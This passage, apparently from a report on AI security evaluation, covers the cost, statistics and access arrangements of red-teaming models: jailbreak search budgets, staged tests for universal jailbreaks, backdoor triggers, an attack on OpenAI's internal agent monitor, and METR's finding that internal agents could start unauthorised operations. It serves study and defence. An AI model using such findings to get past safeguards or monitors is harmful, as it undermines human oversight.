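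Outsiders can check a sealed test without revealing any of its items by submitting systems whose behaviour they already know. A simple agent that obeys every instruction it reads should have an attack success rate close to 100%. If it scores 85%, either some attacks never reach the agent or the judge is missing successes. An agent that does nothing should score zero both on attacks and on the user's tasks, and any other result means that the judge is counting successes that didn't happen.

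The best arrangement is probably to write one pool of scenarios, split it at random, publish half and seal the rest. If outsiders find 12 faults among 300 public scenarios, the host should expect faults in about 4% of the sealed ones and can look for the same kinds of mistake there. The split also helps to detect training on the test. If 2% of attacks succeed against a model in the public half and 12% succeed in the sealed half, the model was probably trained on the public scenarios or its defences were fitted to them. Developers may also learn the general style of the pool from the public half, which would improve both scores, so the gap between them would show only part of the problem. The host therefore has to write new scenarios regularly, retire the old sealed ones and publish them so that outsiders can check the scores that depended on them.

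## What an adversarial evaluation costs

Adaptive attackers, new scenarios and repeated runs make a test more trustworthy, but someone has to pay for them. The charge for using the models is a product:

cost of runs = goals × attacks × attempts × repeats × tokens per run × price per token.

The number of attempts is part of the threat model and sets how many tries the attacker gets at each goal. The tester also repeats the whole evaluation to measure how much the result varies by chance. Adversarial evaluations can cost much more than ordinary benchmarks, mainly because their cost is also multiplied by the number of attacks and the number of attempts. Because the terms multiply, raising four of them by 50% each makes this cost about five times as large. Judging, engineering, isolation and human experts add to the total.

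### A worked budget

Suppose a team tests an agent on 100 tasks with five attacks and eight repeats, and gives the attacker one attempt each time. Each run uses 200,000 tokens, at an average of $3 per million. The test takes 100 × 5 × 8 = 4,000 runs and 800 million tokens, and costs $2,400. If the attacker makes 100 attempts each time, the test takes 400,000 runs and costs $240,000.

A run can reach 200,000 tokens quickly because the model processes the same text many times. Suppose an agent works for 20 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. The finished conversation is only 20,000 tokens long, but the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the model processes about 210,000 tokens in all. Doubling the run to 40 steps would nearly quadruple the total, to about 820,000.

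Developers cache text that a model has just processed and charge much less for reusing it. In the 20-step run, roughly 85% of the tokens are cached input, 10% are new input and 5% are output. The table applies that mix to current list prices, in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and from OpenAI.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Average with caching | Average without caching |
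|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 2.97 | 9.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 | 4.35 | 12.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 0.87 | 2.40 |

So $3 is about right for Claude Fable 5.2 if caching works, and too low by a factor of three if it doesn't. (The table excludes the surcharge for storing text in the cache, which is a quarter of the input price on Anthropic's rate card for Mythos 5.1.) Anthropic also halves that model's prices for batches of requests that can wait. This suits single-message jailbreaks but not agents, which need the result of each step before they can take the next.

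The other costs depend mostly on wages. The next table adds plausible figures to the worked case: ten minutes of machine time per run at $0.20 an hour, 800 human labels at three minutes each and $60 an hour, and three months of an engineer's time at $10,000 a month to build and isolate the environment.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | $2,400 | $240,000 |
| Machines for the sandboxes | $130 | $13,300 |
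| Human labels to check the judge | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Engineering and isolation | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | about $35,000 | about $286,000 |

Tokens make up 7% of the smaller budget and 84% of the larger one. A group that runs small tests therefore saves the most by borrowing an existing environment, while a group that simulates a persistent attacker needs cheaper tokens or fewer runs.

### Costs that security researchers have published

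Attacks on chatbots are cheap. In *AMT-X* (2026), a jailbreak spread over several turns of conversation costs $0.067, and about 70% of that pays for the target's answers. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that develops its own jailbreak strategies. Its two runs cost $115.85 and took about 15 hours in total, and trying the finished attacks on another model adds only $1 to $3. Judging made up 54% to 72% of that spending because three judge models read every response, so a tester who budgets only for the target can underestimate the total cost by a factor of two or three.

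Agents that attack other systems cost more. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, with three attempts at each and a cap of $2.10 per attempt. For most models, the 117 attempts cost between $30 and $95. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% for $42, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% for $95. These costs cover only the models, not servers, storage or the time people spent reviewing results.

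The two cheapest runs in that test were nearly worthless as measurements of skill because the models refused most of the attempts. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117, scored 0% and cost $1.64. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. Those refusals cost almost nothing, so its cost per solved challenge was the lowest of any model, at $0.42. When a run costs unexpectedly little, that is a good reason to check the logs for refusals.

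Larger tasks and token budgets raise the price further. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, with a maximum below $60. Irregular, which ran its own tasks for the same study, paid from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

A run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost AISI at most $1.20 per million, well under the $3 in the worked case, probably because a long run consists almost entirely of cached text. AISI argues that single runs remain affordable and that the total depends mainly on the number of tasks and repeats. At $10 a run, five runs on each of the 71 narrow tasks described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* would cost $3,550 per model.

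The most detailed public accounts of cost are for agents that were not under attack. Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026) gathered them in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* for the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI evaluation. Their main example, from April 2026, is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran nine models on nine benchmarks. Its 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. An independent reproduction cost about $46,000.

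Those benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service, so they indicate what it costs to run agents but are a poor guide to what it costs to attack them. They also show how unreliable a single run is. On one customer service benchmark, an agent that succeeded in 60% of single runs succeeded in all eight runs only 25% of the time. A single run can't show a business how often all eight runs will succeed, or a defender how often an attacker will succeed at least once in eight attempts. Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill to roughly $320,000.

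The choice of scaffold can affect cost as much as the choice of model. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. In another comparison, on web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171, about a ninth of the cost.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Small differences between low attack success rates are expensive to detect. Suppose a tester wants a 5% significance level (the chance of reporting a difference when there is none) and 80% power (the chance of finding a difference that exists). To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, each system needs about

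n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. For 4% against 2%, n is about 1,140. For 40% against 20%, it is only about 80, and for 0.4% against 0.2% it is about 11,700. In all three cases one system is twice as easy to attack as the other, so the comparison gets more expensive as defences improve. At the worked case's $0.60 a run, the three comparisons would cost about $48, $680 and $7,000 per system.

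The worked budget allows 800 runs for each attack, which is too few to separate 4% from 2%. It is also worth less than 800 independent runs, because eight repeats on one task tend to have similar outcomes. If the correlation between repeats on the same task is ρ and there are m repeats, the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With m = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the 800 runs give only about as much information as 178 independent runs. This matters if the team wants to draw conclusions about tasks outside its list, as it usually does. Adding tasks would help much more than adding repeats, but it takes skilled work rather than just tokens.

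When no attack succeeds, the tester can still calculate an upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. With no successes in 100 runs, the upper bound is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a success, which would cost $1,800 in the worked case, or $180,000 if each run allows 100 tries. The bound applies only to the attacks and goals that the tester sampled.

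Cyber ranges are a harder case because every run is long. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed one range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports six of ten for a later version of the same model. The 95% intervals for these completion rates are about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, so the completions alone are weak evidence that the later version was better. Reliably telling 30% from 60% would take about 40 runs of each version. At 100 million tokens a run and $3 per million tokens, those runs could cost up to $12,000 per version.

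AISI gets more information from its ten runs by counting the steps completed as well as full completions. The earlier version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the steps in a run depend on each other, so ten runs of 32 steps are much weaker evidence than 320 separate tasks.

### How a cheap test understates danger

Stopping each run early is the easiest way to save money on an agent test, but it can miss successes that need a longer run. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who capped runs at 2.5 million tokens would have recorded all of these as failures.

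The cap doesn't affect all tasks equally. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person, and found that

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b,

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. An hour of human work corresponds to millions of tokens, and a week of it to billions. A low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the ones most like a real intrusion.

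AISI summarises a model's skill as a time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, it estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. At $3 per million tokens, those budgets cost at most $7.50 and $150 per run. A reader who sees only the 2-hour estimate might conclude that these models can handle a small piece of an attack, but the 14-hour estimate suggests that they can do more than a full day of expert work unaided.

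The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. When AISI published its earlier horizon estimates, the longest task in its narrow suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight or more, so a 14-hour horizon probably extrapolates beyond the tasks. AISI also said then that without the 2.5-million-token cap, its best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The capped test still understates what the models can do, because they clearly do far better with more tokens.

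The token cap also lowers the measured rate of improvement. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted growth in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a long run. A government that tested only at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

The 2.5-million cap is still useful for comparing new models with old ones under the same conditions, which is why AISI uses it. A low cap also keeps the strongest models from solving everything, which would leave nothing to compare. But it is a mistake to treat a number designed for comparison as an estimate of what an attacker could do.

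Fifty million tokens is not enough to find the limit of a model's performance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a model's success rate as still rising if, at the token cap, it grows by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models it tested on AISI's narrow cyber tasks met that condition. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high but incomplete score.

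A criminal who wants to enter one company's network can pay for 100 runs at $10 each, or $1,000, and needs only one to work. A tester who gave the same 100 runs to each of 71 tasks would pay $71,000 per model. Attackers' costs are also falling, since Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1. A test based on what attackers can afford today may therefore become outdated while the model is still current.

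More tokens help little on some tasks. Nearly doubling the usual token budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points. In a test by Kassianik and colleagues in which agents investigated a past attack using security records, doubling one model's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. On their hacking challenges, by contrast, raising the same model's cap from $0.80 to $2.10 raised its score from 76.1% to 86.4%.

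AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by plotting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, against the budget for each attempt. The cost per success starts high because very short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker and a sensible one for routine tests. It is too low for finding the limit of what a model can do, because the hardest tasks may be solvable only with a much larger one.

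### Cutting the number of tasks

Subsampling works very well for static tests, in which a model answers fixed questions. Ghosh and colleagues describe research on HELM, a large collection of such tests, in which cutting computation by a factor of 100 to 200 barely changed the ranking of models. Many questions were redundant, because a model that got one right nearly always got certain others right too.

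The best comparable method for agents gives a 2- to 3.5-fold saving by keeping only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. Each remaining task is a long run with its own random variation, so there is less redundancy to remove. The method would reduce the cost of running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with eight repeats from $320,000 to between $91,000 and $160,000.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, test how well agents find and repair security flaws in code, choosing tasks as they go, much as some computerised school exams do. They give each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β and a discrimination α, which measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. The probability of success is

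p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))),

and the information a task provides about the agent's ability is α²p(1 − p). This is greatest when p is 50%. For the same α, a task that an agent solves half the time provides about five times as much information as one it solves 95% of the time. After each round, the software looks for the levels of ability where it has many agents but too little information. It then picks suitable tasks, or has other agents write new ones. Luo and colleagues got similar ability estimates with up to 29.5% fewer tasks, a saving of about 1.4 times.

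All of these methods aim to rank systems or estimate their average ability. Security testers often care about rare cases, and choosing tasks of middling difficulty removes them. The filter would drop an attack goal that almost always fails, or a task that agents solve in one run out of fifty, even though that one success may be the first sign of a dangerous new skill. Subsampling is a good way to check whether a recent change made a system worse, but it provides only weak evidence that a system is safe.

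Trial runs save money without this drawback. Ghosh and colleagues report that environment errors occurred in about 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, and that its organisers had to withdraw one scaffold after they found in their logs that test data had leaked into it. A tester who runs five tasks and reads the logs before paying for 5,000 runs can catch many such faults for a few dollars.

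### Testing in stages

FAR.AI's leaderboard is a well-documented example of staged testing. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques. They wanted to try each one on 360 harmful requests in five domains, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. On four models, that would have taken 2.16 million trials, which they considered too expensive.

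They first tried every jailbreak on eight of the 72 requests in each domain, which took 240,000 trials, a ninth of the number needed for all 72. If a jailbreak worked on at least four of the eight, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal for a model and domain if it succeeded on 75% of the 72.

The first stage mostly discards the right candidates. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% has about a 3% chance of failing it, compared with about 94% for one with a true success rate of 20%. But the automated judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks that human labellers identified. With that error rate, the 75% jailbreak would fail the first stage about a fifth of the time, so a cheap first stage needs an accurate judge.

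Timm and colleagues also adapt the cost formula to estimate what an attacker would pay, which is roughly the price per trial times the number of jailbreaks tried times the number of trials for each. An attacker needs 103 trials to confirm that a jailbreak succeeds more than 75% of the time, based on a power calculation like the one for comparing two rates. First testing each candidate on eight requests cut the estimated cost of a universal chemical weapons jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102.

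Across all domains, finding a jailbreak by random search cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they used the rule of three to calculate a lower bound of $14,200 per domain for those two models, assuming that a jailbreak exists among the combinations in the search space. The dollar amounts depend on several choices and assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

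Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, because running a separate search against each model would have cost too much with so many jailbreaks and requests. Their results therefore describe resistance to fixed attacks only.

Another form of staging is to stop attacking a goal after the first success. If each try succeeds with probability p and the limit is K tries, the average number of tries is

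(1 − (1 − p)^K) / p.

If the tester allows up to K = 100 tries but stops at the first success, an attack takes about 43 tries on average when each try has a probability p = 2% of succeeding, and about 95 when p is 0.1%. Stopping early saves more than half the cost on a weak system and almost nothing on a strong one. It also makes the result depend on a single verdict from the judge, so the tester should check those successes by hand.

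### Forecasting from shorter runs

One long run gives the results for every smaller budget. If an agent found the flag after 12 million tokens, it would have failed with a cap of 10 million and succeeded with 15 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* builds its curves this way, and Kassianik and colleagues did the same with dollars to get their result for the $0.80 cap. The method assumes that the agent doesn't know its budget, since an agent that expected to stop at 10 million tokens might work differently.

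Predicting large-budget results from small-budget runs would save much more money, but it is much less reliable. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. Suppose an agent solves 10% of tasks with 1.25 million tokens and 14% with 2.5 million. Reaching 50 million takes another 4.3 doublings, so the forecast is 14 + 4.3 × 4, or about 31%. If the curve flattens at 10 million, the true figure is 22%. It could also be well above 31% if the larger budget lets the agent solve a new group of tasks.

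On The Last Ones, this kind of forecast would have failed if the tester had counted only finished attacks, because no attack finished on a budget below 30 million. Counting completed steps gives the tester a curve to extend, though later steps may be harder than earlier ones. AISI is working on forecasting methods and lists the question as open. Until it is answered, the safest plan is to run most tasks on a small budget and a random sample of them at full length, then check the forecast against the sample.

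Forecasting the effect of more attempts looks more promising. Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts, with small errors. Doing this would cut the cost by nine-tenths. But their evidence comes from chatbot jailbreaks, where each attempt is short and starts afresh. For agents, many short runs can't replace one long run, because twenty runs of 2.5 million tokens will never solve a task that takes 10 million.

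### Sharing logs through Every Eval Ever

Different groups often pay for the same runs. A developer tests a model on a benchmark, a university repeats part of the test, and an auditor repeats it too, because the developer and the university published only final scores. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe a common file format for results and a public collection that anyone can add to. By May 2026, the collection held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. They conservatively estimate that rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

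Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. A second, optional file can hold every prompt, answer and tool call. Software converts logs from Inspect and two other widely used harnesses into this format, so a team that already uses Inspect has little extra work.

The optional file is the most valuable one for security tests because another team can use it to recount or rejudge the results, or to see what a lower token cap would have shown, without paying for the runs again.

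So far, many records lack the details needed to compare them. The service or software that ran the model is missing or marked unknown in 98% of the results. Averaged over the collection's 31 reporting formats, only 23% of results include the temperature and 23% include the maximum number of tokens. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records on purpose, because a stricter rule would exclude most already published results. That is a reasonable way to start a collection, but readers can learn very little about what an agent can do from a score without its token limit.

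Ghosh and colleagues argue that using each expensive result just twice would save more money than all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. This seems optimistic, since using a result twice halves the cost per use, and choosing agent tasks by difficulty already saves at least as much. The two approaches can be combined, and their savings multiply.

Security testers will probably save less from shared logs than others will. Some of their logs contain working attacks that they can't publish. They also can't tell from last year's logs how this year's model will respond, so they have to run an adaptive attack against the new model at full cost. Shared logs can still spare a team the cost of rerunning older models for comparison, and they provide many real responses for measuring a judge's errors before the expensive runs begin.

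## Who is allowed to test, and with what access

A team with enough money to test a model may still be unable to do so. It needs permission, because the developer's terms may forbid attacks on the model. It needs deep enough access, because some weaknesses don't show in the answers an ordinary customer sees. It also needs time before release, because criminals can look for the same weaknesses once the model is public.

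A tester who clears one of these barriers can still face the others. A professor who downloads an open-weight model has very deep access and no account that could be suspended, but usually gets the model only when everyone else does. A government institute may receive an unreleased model with its safeguards off but have only a week to test it.

### What each level of access can answer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels by depth. With *black-box* access, testers send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each token, or some control over them, such as fine-tuning (further training on the testers' own data). *White-box* access gives access to the rest of the internals, including activations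 (the numbers the model computes while processing text) and gradients (which show how a small change would alter its output).

Black-box access can go well beyond the public product to include a version of the model that was not trained to refuse requests, a switch that turns off the filters, and the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers.

| Access | Security question a tester can answer | What stays uncertain |
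|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can a customer break the product as sold? | Whether a failed attempt reflects a refusal, a filter or a lack of skill |
| Interface without safeguards | How much could the model do for someone who got past its safeguards? | Whether a better scaffold or prompt would get more out of it |
| Raw reasoning | Did the model fail at the task, or decline to try? | Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer |
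| Token probabilities and fine-tuning | How likely is a rare harmful answer, and can training bring back a suppressed skill? | Behaviour that neither method happens to bring out |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Does the model contain hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger? | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Company information | Do the filters, monitors and internal tests work as the company describes? | Whether the information is complete |

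The gap between the top two rows is wide. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused every attempt, so the score reflects how the product behaves and doesn't measure the model's skill.

Access to token probabilities helps most with rare events. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model will reveal a secret key eight tokens long, and at each step the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5. The chance of a full leak is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. A black-box tester who makes 100 attempts has a 68% chance of seeing no leak. A tester who can read the probability of each token in the key can calculate the leak rate after one pass by multiplying the eight probabilities. The calculation covers only that exact text, so it would miss a leak in which the model spells the key backwards.

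Deeper access matters even more for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a specific trigger sets off. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers, far too many to try. White-box testers can instead look for traces of the behaviour inside the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that the different kinds of access can't fully replace one another, because even a complete description of the training data wouldn't make such a backdoor easy to find from outside.

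The evidence for white-box testing comes almost entirely from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. It would probably work on closed models too, since they are built in much the same way, but nobody has measured how much it would add.

The information companies give evaluators ranges from a one-line assurance to full transcripts. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. A developer can provide such an assurance with almost no effort, and an evaluator can't check it. More detailed information can make a test stronger, as when knowing MELON's full design strengthened the adaptive attacks on it.

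The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill the gap:

- *AL1* combines black-box access with minimal information. It suits a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- *AL2* adds grey-box access and more detail about internal tests and settings. It suits a model that is clearly more capable than the last one.
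- *AL3* adds white-box access and comprehensive information. It suits a very large jump in capability, or a release that depends on the result of the test.

They think developers could offer AL2 now without much risk. They interpreted for themselves how these levels correspond to the code, and a developer could defend a narrower interpretation.

### A week or a month

Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

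In a week, testers can run public benchmarks and the attacks they already have. They usually can't design a new test, build a scaffold for the model or repeat a run that failed because a tool broke. An adaptive attack is especially hard to fit in, because the attacker has to study the defence before tuning the attack.

With one copy of Zero Energy, a tester could finish 10 runs in a week, or 43 in four weeks, if each took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. A comparison that needs about 40 runs, such as telling a 30% completion rate from a 60% one, therefore fits into four weeks but not one. Testers could finish the runs sooner with more copies of the range, but people would still have to read the logs.

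Developers have reasons to prefer a short test, since a long one occupies their staff and may delay a release. The model may also change during a long test, so evaluators may be testing a different version from the one the public gets. They can deal with this by repeating a small part of the test on the final version.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review window for frontier models. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the accompanying test framework in August, but it had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).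 Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether its tests were any good.

### What different testers get

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) sorts evaluators by their independence: the developer's own staff, contractors, and people with no contract. For closed models, more independent evaluators usually have less access.

| Tester | Usual access to closed models | Before release? |
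|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Versions with reduced safeguards, and details of the filters | Often |
| Invited evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | From a few days with a model to weeks inside the company | Often |
| Security professionals whom the developer has vetted | Models that refuse less security work | Sometimes |
| Most academics | The public interface | No |

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. That count is hard to interpret because an evaluation could be a quick check or a month's work. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can use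 secret knowledge of real attacks, but the public can't check the results.

The institutes can also examine safeguards closely. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and AISI several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. An academic who attacks the same filters through the public interface often can't tell whether a filter or the model itself blocked a request.

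Some private evaluators now get access to AI companies' internal systems and information. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. Customers never use that system, so evaluators could not have found these vulnerabilities through a public interface. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more control over what it wrote, than evaluators had received before. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

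This kind of access may become more common. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will embed external evaluators with "employee-like access". In the accord, dated 29 September 2026, the companies commit to having an independent party assess their controls. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that the embedded experts will be able to raise the alarm if they see a problem. But the accord has no legal force, sets no detailed standards for the audits and names no auditors, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

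All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. An embedded evaluator sees far more than an academic does, but also has more to lose by publishing something the company dislikes. A fixed term of access and a written right to publish would reduce the pressure to hold back such findings.

### Permission and the safe harbor proposal

Academics who work through public interfaces first face a legal problem. A company's terms may ban attempts to bypass its safeguards, which would rule out jailbreak tests. They may also ban "automatic data collection", which could cover any harness that sends thousands of prompts.

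*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing works. Subscription fees lost to suspensions can add up to hundreds of dollars. In response, some researchers choose milder attacks or tell only a few friends what they found. Others work on open-weight models because nobody can close their account.

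This evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers who had decided to do such work anyway. It leaves out anyone the terms scared off completely, so it shows that the deterrent exists but not how much research it has prevented.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to penalise these researchers' accounts, or at least to restore them after a fair appeal. Both would cover research into every kind of output that the company's usage policy prohibits.

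Software security is the model for this. Researchers look for flaws in other companies' products, report them privately and usually wait 90 days before publishing. Many companies promise not to sue people who follow these rules, and the US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The same reasoning applies well to AI, because criminals will look for jailbreaks whether or not honest researchers are allowed to.

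The analogy with software security is weaker when it comes to control of the system being tested. A software researcher can often attack a copy on their own computer, but a closed AI model runs on its developer's servers, and every attack goes through an account that the developer can close. AI researchers therefore need a promise that their accounts will stay open as well as a promise of legal protection.

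A company can waive its own claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and under the part of US copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. But the waiver doesn't bind prosecutors, and some outputs, especially certain images, are illegal to generate for any purpose.

### Would criminals claim the same protection?

Longpre and colleagues say that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court or company judges afterwards, so someone caught misusing a model couldn't qualify just by claiming to be doing research. Someone who reported a flaw promptly, harmed nobody and deleted any private data they came across would qualify, but someone who used a jailbreak to write malware and then sent it to victims wouldn't.

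This answers the objection to the legal promise, since a lawsuit comes after the attack. The technical promise is harder to defend because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account during the attack. If it hesitates because the account might belong to a researcher, a criminal gets more attempts.

Longpre and colleagues suggest appeals as one solution. The company can still suspend an account at once, so a criminal gains no extra time. But if few of the people appealing are researchers, even accurate reviewers can restore many impostors' accounts. Suppose 20 suspended researchers appeal, along with 200 other users who invent research projects. If the reviewers judge 95% of appeals correctly, they will restore the accounts of 19 researchers and 10 impostors, so about a third of the restored accounts will belong to impostors.

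The other proposed solution is to approve researchers in advance. A university or nonprofit vets its own researchers and gives them access keys that the developer can trace to the institution. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Impostors would have to deceive the institution before they could start, and the institution would answer for any misuse. This is probably the better method for high-risk tests, with appeals for everyone else.

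### What companies have adopted

OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after it saw a draft of the proposal. Other developers made slow progress. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. A follow-up proposal from the same year, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, recommends that developers combine legal protection with a broad programme for reporting flaws, modelled on bug bounties.

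HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers whom a third party sues over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026). The protection covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. With an email agent, the model's developer could permit an attack while the company that runs the mailbox doesn't. Researchers can avoid this problem by using dummy services, as AgentDojo does.

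CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI chooses who joins its network of testers and what they work on, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects only actions "minimally required" to show a vulnerability exists.

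That wording works for a traditional security flaw, where one working example is enough, but it works poorly for measuring how often an attack succeeds. Showing that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 attempts, and a researcher would struggle to describe all of them as the minimum. A safe harbor meant to cover evaluation has to permit repeated attacks, up to an agreed limit.

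### Models reserved for vetted users

A safe harbor doesn't help researchers who have no access to the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so they could find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers did. By 22 May the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*. OpenAI announced on 14 April that it was expanding a similar programme for security professionals.

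This is a reasonable way to give defenders a head start, but it does little for people who want to test the model itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders. A bank's security team wants a model that will search the bank's code without refusing, while an evaluator wants to attack the model's filters, compare its versions and publish how often it fails. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme doesn't extend to other kinds of evaluation.

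Independent researchers can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, Figueiredo (2026) quotes AISI's Andrew Strait as saying that open models may be only five to seven months behind. On that estimate, restricted release gives defenders a head start of about half a year and delays excluded researchers by about as long.

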